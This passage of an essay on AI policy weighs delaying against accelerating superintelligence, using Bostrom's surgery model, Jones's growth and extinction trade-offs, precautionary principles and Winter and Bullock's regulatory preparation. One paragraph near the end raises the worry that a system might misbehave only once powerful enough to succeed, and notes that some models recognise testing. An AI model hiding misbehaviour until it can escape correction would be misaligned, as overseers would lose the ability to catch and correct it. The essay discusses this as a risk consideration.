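Barnett's better argument is that a delay might only postpone a world run by machines. Supporters of a delay can count the far future in its favour only if they show that it would make a bad outcome permanently less likely. That's a fair demand, but it means the argument again depends on how much risk a delay removes.

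Delaying AI has a downside even for someone who cares only about the far future, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the risk from AI faster than the other dangers add up. For example, if war and disease had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking.

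### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) returns to the question but considers only people who are already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

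A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. His formula implies that people should stop waiting once the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch at a risk of about 19%.

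Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, or one in 40, because people have 40 years left on average. But only about 0.75% of people die each year, since most of the world is young or middle-aged, so his assumption more than triples the number of deaths during a short delay. The table compares his results with what the same formula gives at 0.75%.

| Risk today | Risk removed each year | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
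|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The 11.4-year figure is slightly too high, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be around ten years. With a realistic death rate, Bostrom's model therefore supports much longer delays than he reports when the risk is around 20%. It still gives no reason to wait when the risk is 5% and safety research is slow.

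In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself before deploying it. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose when the system arrived, Bostrom's advice would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build it quickly and then pause before deploying it.

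A company might find it very hard to pause at that point. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would need its rivals to pause too. A pause before deployment also wouldn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

The 97% figure is hard to accept. If only life-years count, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people, so the same calculation would favour a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each. Bostrom doesn't present the figure as an acceptable risk. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and his later models give less weight to each extra year. But launching at a 50% risk is still the better choice in one of them if there is no safety progress, people discount the future by 3% a year, and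 they expect life afterwards to be twice as good.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way and gambled humanity's survival on a faint hope of immortality. Another reader found the paper's moral assumptions unpersuasive. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people's interests as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

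Most people seem to care about the future without having thought much about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that British and American participants generally didn't think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More of them thought so when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Accelerationists can cite the general finding, while their critics can cite the responses participants gave when asked to think about the long term.

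### Wealth and longer lives

Accelerationists promise both wealth and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) shows that these benefits justify very different levels of risk. His results depend on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or more, there is a limit that wellbeing cannot exceed however much income grows.

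In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

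His second model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a few percent risk of extinction, while halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Extra money soon stops making people much better off, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. So Andreessen's claim about saving lives supports taking much bigger risks than a promise of abundance does.

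Giving more weight to the future can favour caution or speed. In Jones's calculations for unlimited income, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 and AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

But Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which few critics propose. He accepts that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and most people who worry about humanity's future would disagree. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model lets society pause. An error in its code was corrected in August 2025, and in the corrected model a pause was best for some parameter values.

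### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Governments endorsed a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This allows governments to act on incomplete evidence, but doesn't oblige them to stop everything that might be dangerous. A strong version requires anyone who wants to do something that might cause serious harm to show first that it is safe.

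The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Applied to AI, it would forbid building the technology, which might cause a catastrophe, and also forbid delaying it, since people might die of diseases it could have cured. Sunstein argued that people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice only some of the risks.

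This objection defeats the strong version, and it means that anyone who invokes precaution against AI must also apply it to delay. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic or irreversible harm. When nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, governments may have good reason to guard against the worst one, as long as they consider what they give up by taking precautions and what new dangers the precautions create.

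Accelerationists have rival principles. Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies by default and society deals with most problems after they appear. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate and requires anyone considering a restriction to count the benefits it would prevent. He also wanted known harms to take priority over hypothetical ones.

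| Principle | What happens by default | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | Developers wait | Developers must show that the technology is safe |
| Weak precaution | Governments may act on incomplete evidence | Governments must show a credible threat and a reasonable remedy |
| Sunstein's principle for catastrophes | Governments may guard against the worst case | Governments must show that the worst case is realistic and the remedy isn't worse |
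| Permissionless innovation | Developers go ahead | Critics must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow |
| Proactionary principle | Developers go ahead | Those who want a restriction must justify it, including the benefits lost |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers told the company that they couldn't say whether the model was safe. Strong precaution would have required OpenAI to hold the model back, while under Thierer's approach the researchers' uncertainty was no reason to stop the release. Neither result seems satisfactory, because when nobody can meet the burden of proof, the outcome depends on who bears it and not on the evidence.

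Sunstein's narrower principle seems to favour caution about AI, since extinction is the worst possible outcome. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) object that developers in authoritarian states would probably continue if democracies stopped, and that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is possible whether or not people build AI, calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't help them decide whether to build it.

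The second objection is weaker against a short delay. Delaying advanced AI by a year adds one more year in which a war or pandemic might happen, and most wars and pandemics would leave survivors. So Sunstein's principle still gives some support to a short delay, if the delay makes AI safer.

### When the numbers are guesses

A calculation based on guesses can still rule out some options. For example, waiting a decade to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would do people now alive far more harm than good. The calculation is much less useful for choosing between moderate positions. With a 0.75% death rate and safety research that removes 10% of the risk each year, launching is better under Bostrom's formula only when the risk is below about 6%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace reported put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Two researchers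 whose guesses fall within that range could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour speed. Suppose there is an even chance that a year's delay does nothing and an even chance that it cuts the risk of extinction by three percentage points. The average cut is 1.5 points, twice the break-even. The delay is therefore worth it, even though accelerationists are right that it may well achieve nothing.

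But the delay could also backfire. If there is a 50% chance that it cuts the risk by three points, a 25% chance that it does nothing and a 25% chance that it raises the risk by three points, the average cut is 0.75 points, which is exactly the break-even. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. For example, work might move into military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps suddenly when it ends. A supporter of delay has to count these dangers too, so the design of a pause matters as much as its length.

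Barnett doubts that pausing makes technologies safer. He says aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. He thinks AI is following the same pattern, since frontier models have become better at following safety rules and doing what users want. He finds no evidence that this behaviour is deceptive.

Trial and error works when people notice an error and survive it. The Hugging Face break-in was such an error, and OpenAI planned better security afterwards. But if a system misbehaved only after it became powerful enough to succeed, there might be no small failures to learn from. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes this worry more serious but doesn't show that current models are deceiving anyone.

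Trial and error also takes time. If society learns by living with each generation of models, releasing them in quick succession leaves less time to learn from each one. Barnett could correctly reply that a complete halt would also stop the learning. His argument therefore supports continuing to use AI, but not going as fast as possible.

### Keeping the option open

Governments could also put off the decision. Winter and Bullock want them to avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They think AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, though nobody knows what it will be able to do. They expect its military uses to make some government oversight unavoidable, and say governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

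Their proposals include mandatory reports from developers, government testing of models and stronger security for model weights. They say a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even when the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees, such as those responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks.

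Winter and Bullock would let agencies update the definition of a frontier model. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and legislators would have needed a new law to change that limit. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its very capable R1.

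Preparation like this can make waiting the better choice. In the earlier example of a rule that costs 10 and might prevent a harm of 30, acting at once was worth 2 and waiting for evidence was worth 8 − 0.4h, where h is the harm done before a late rule takes effect. If an unprepared government is so slow that h is 20, waiting is worth nothing. If it spends 1 on preparation and reduces h to 5, waiting is worth 6, or 5 after paying for the preparation, which is more than acting at once.

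But the government has to start early. If it needs three years to build a capable agency, and only one year passes between the first clear warning and a catastrophe, it must begin at least two years before the warning. Winter and Bullock therefore think governments should spend almost any amount on preparation, even if each measure has a 95% chance of being a waste. The cost would be small compared with what companies spend on AI.

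Accelerationists have some reason to be suspicious of regulators, because an agency with staff and powers will probably look for ways to use them. Winter and Bullock also warn that regulation is hard to change once it exists. But the reporting rules they propose wouldn't let officials stop a model, which leaves less room for the kind of abuse people worried about in June 2026. Winter and Bullock think that optimists and pessimists should both want a competent government, whatever they want it to do.

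More seriously, their plan keeps only some options open. They oppose an international ban on frontier development and think it has no realistic chance in the near term. But a joint slowdown with China would also take years to prepare, since each country would need ways to check the other's data centres. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to start that work. A government that followed Winter and Bullock's argument consistently would prepare for a pause too, even if it hoped never to use one.

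Waiting to regulate also keeps options open only until a harm becomes irreversible. Even a well-staffed agency can't recall published model weights, and widespread dependence on AI would make a later rule more expensive. A light rule on the few irreversible actions may therefore keep more options open than no rule.

Waiting to build AI keeps open the option of building it later, but people who die in the meantime won't benefit from it. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because whoever is in charge might always find a reason to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant government or international body controlled the timing. Anyone who believes that advanced AI is inevitable has even less reason to fear a permanent pause.
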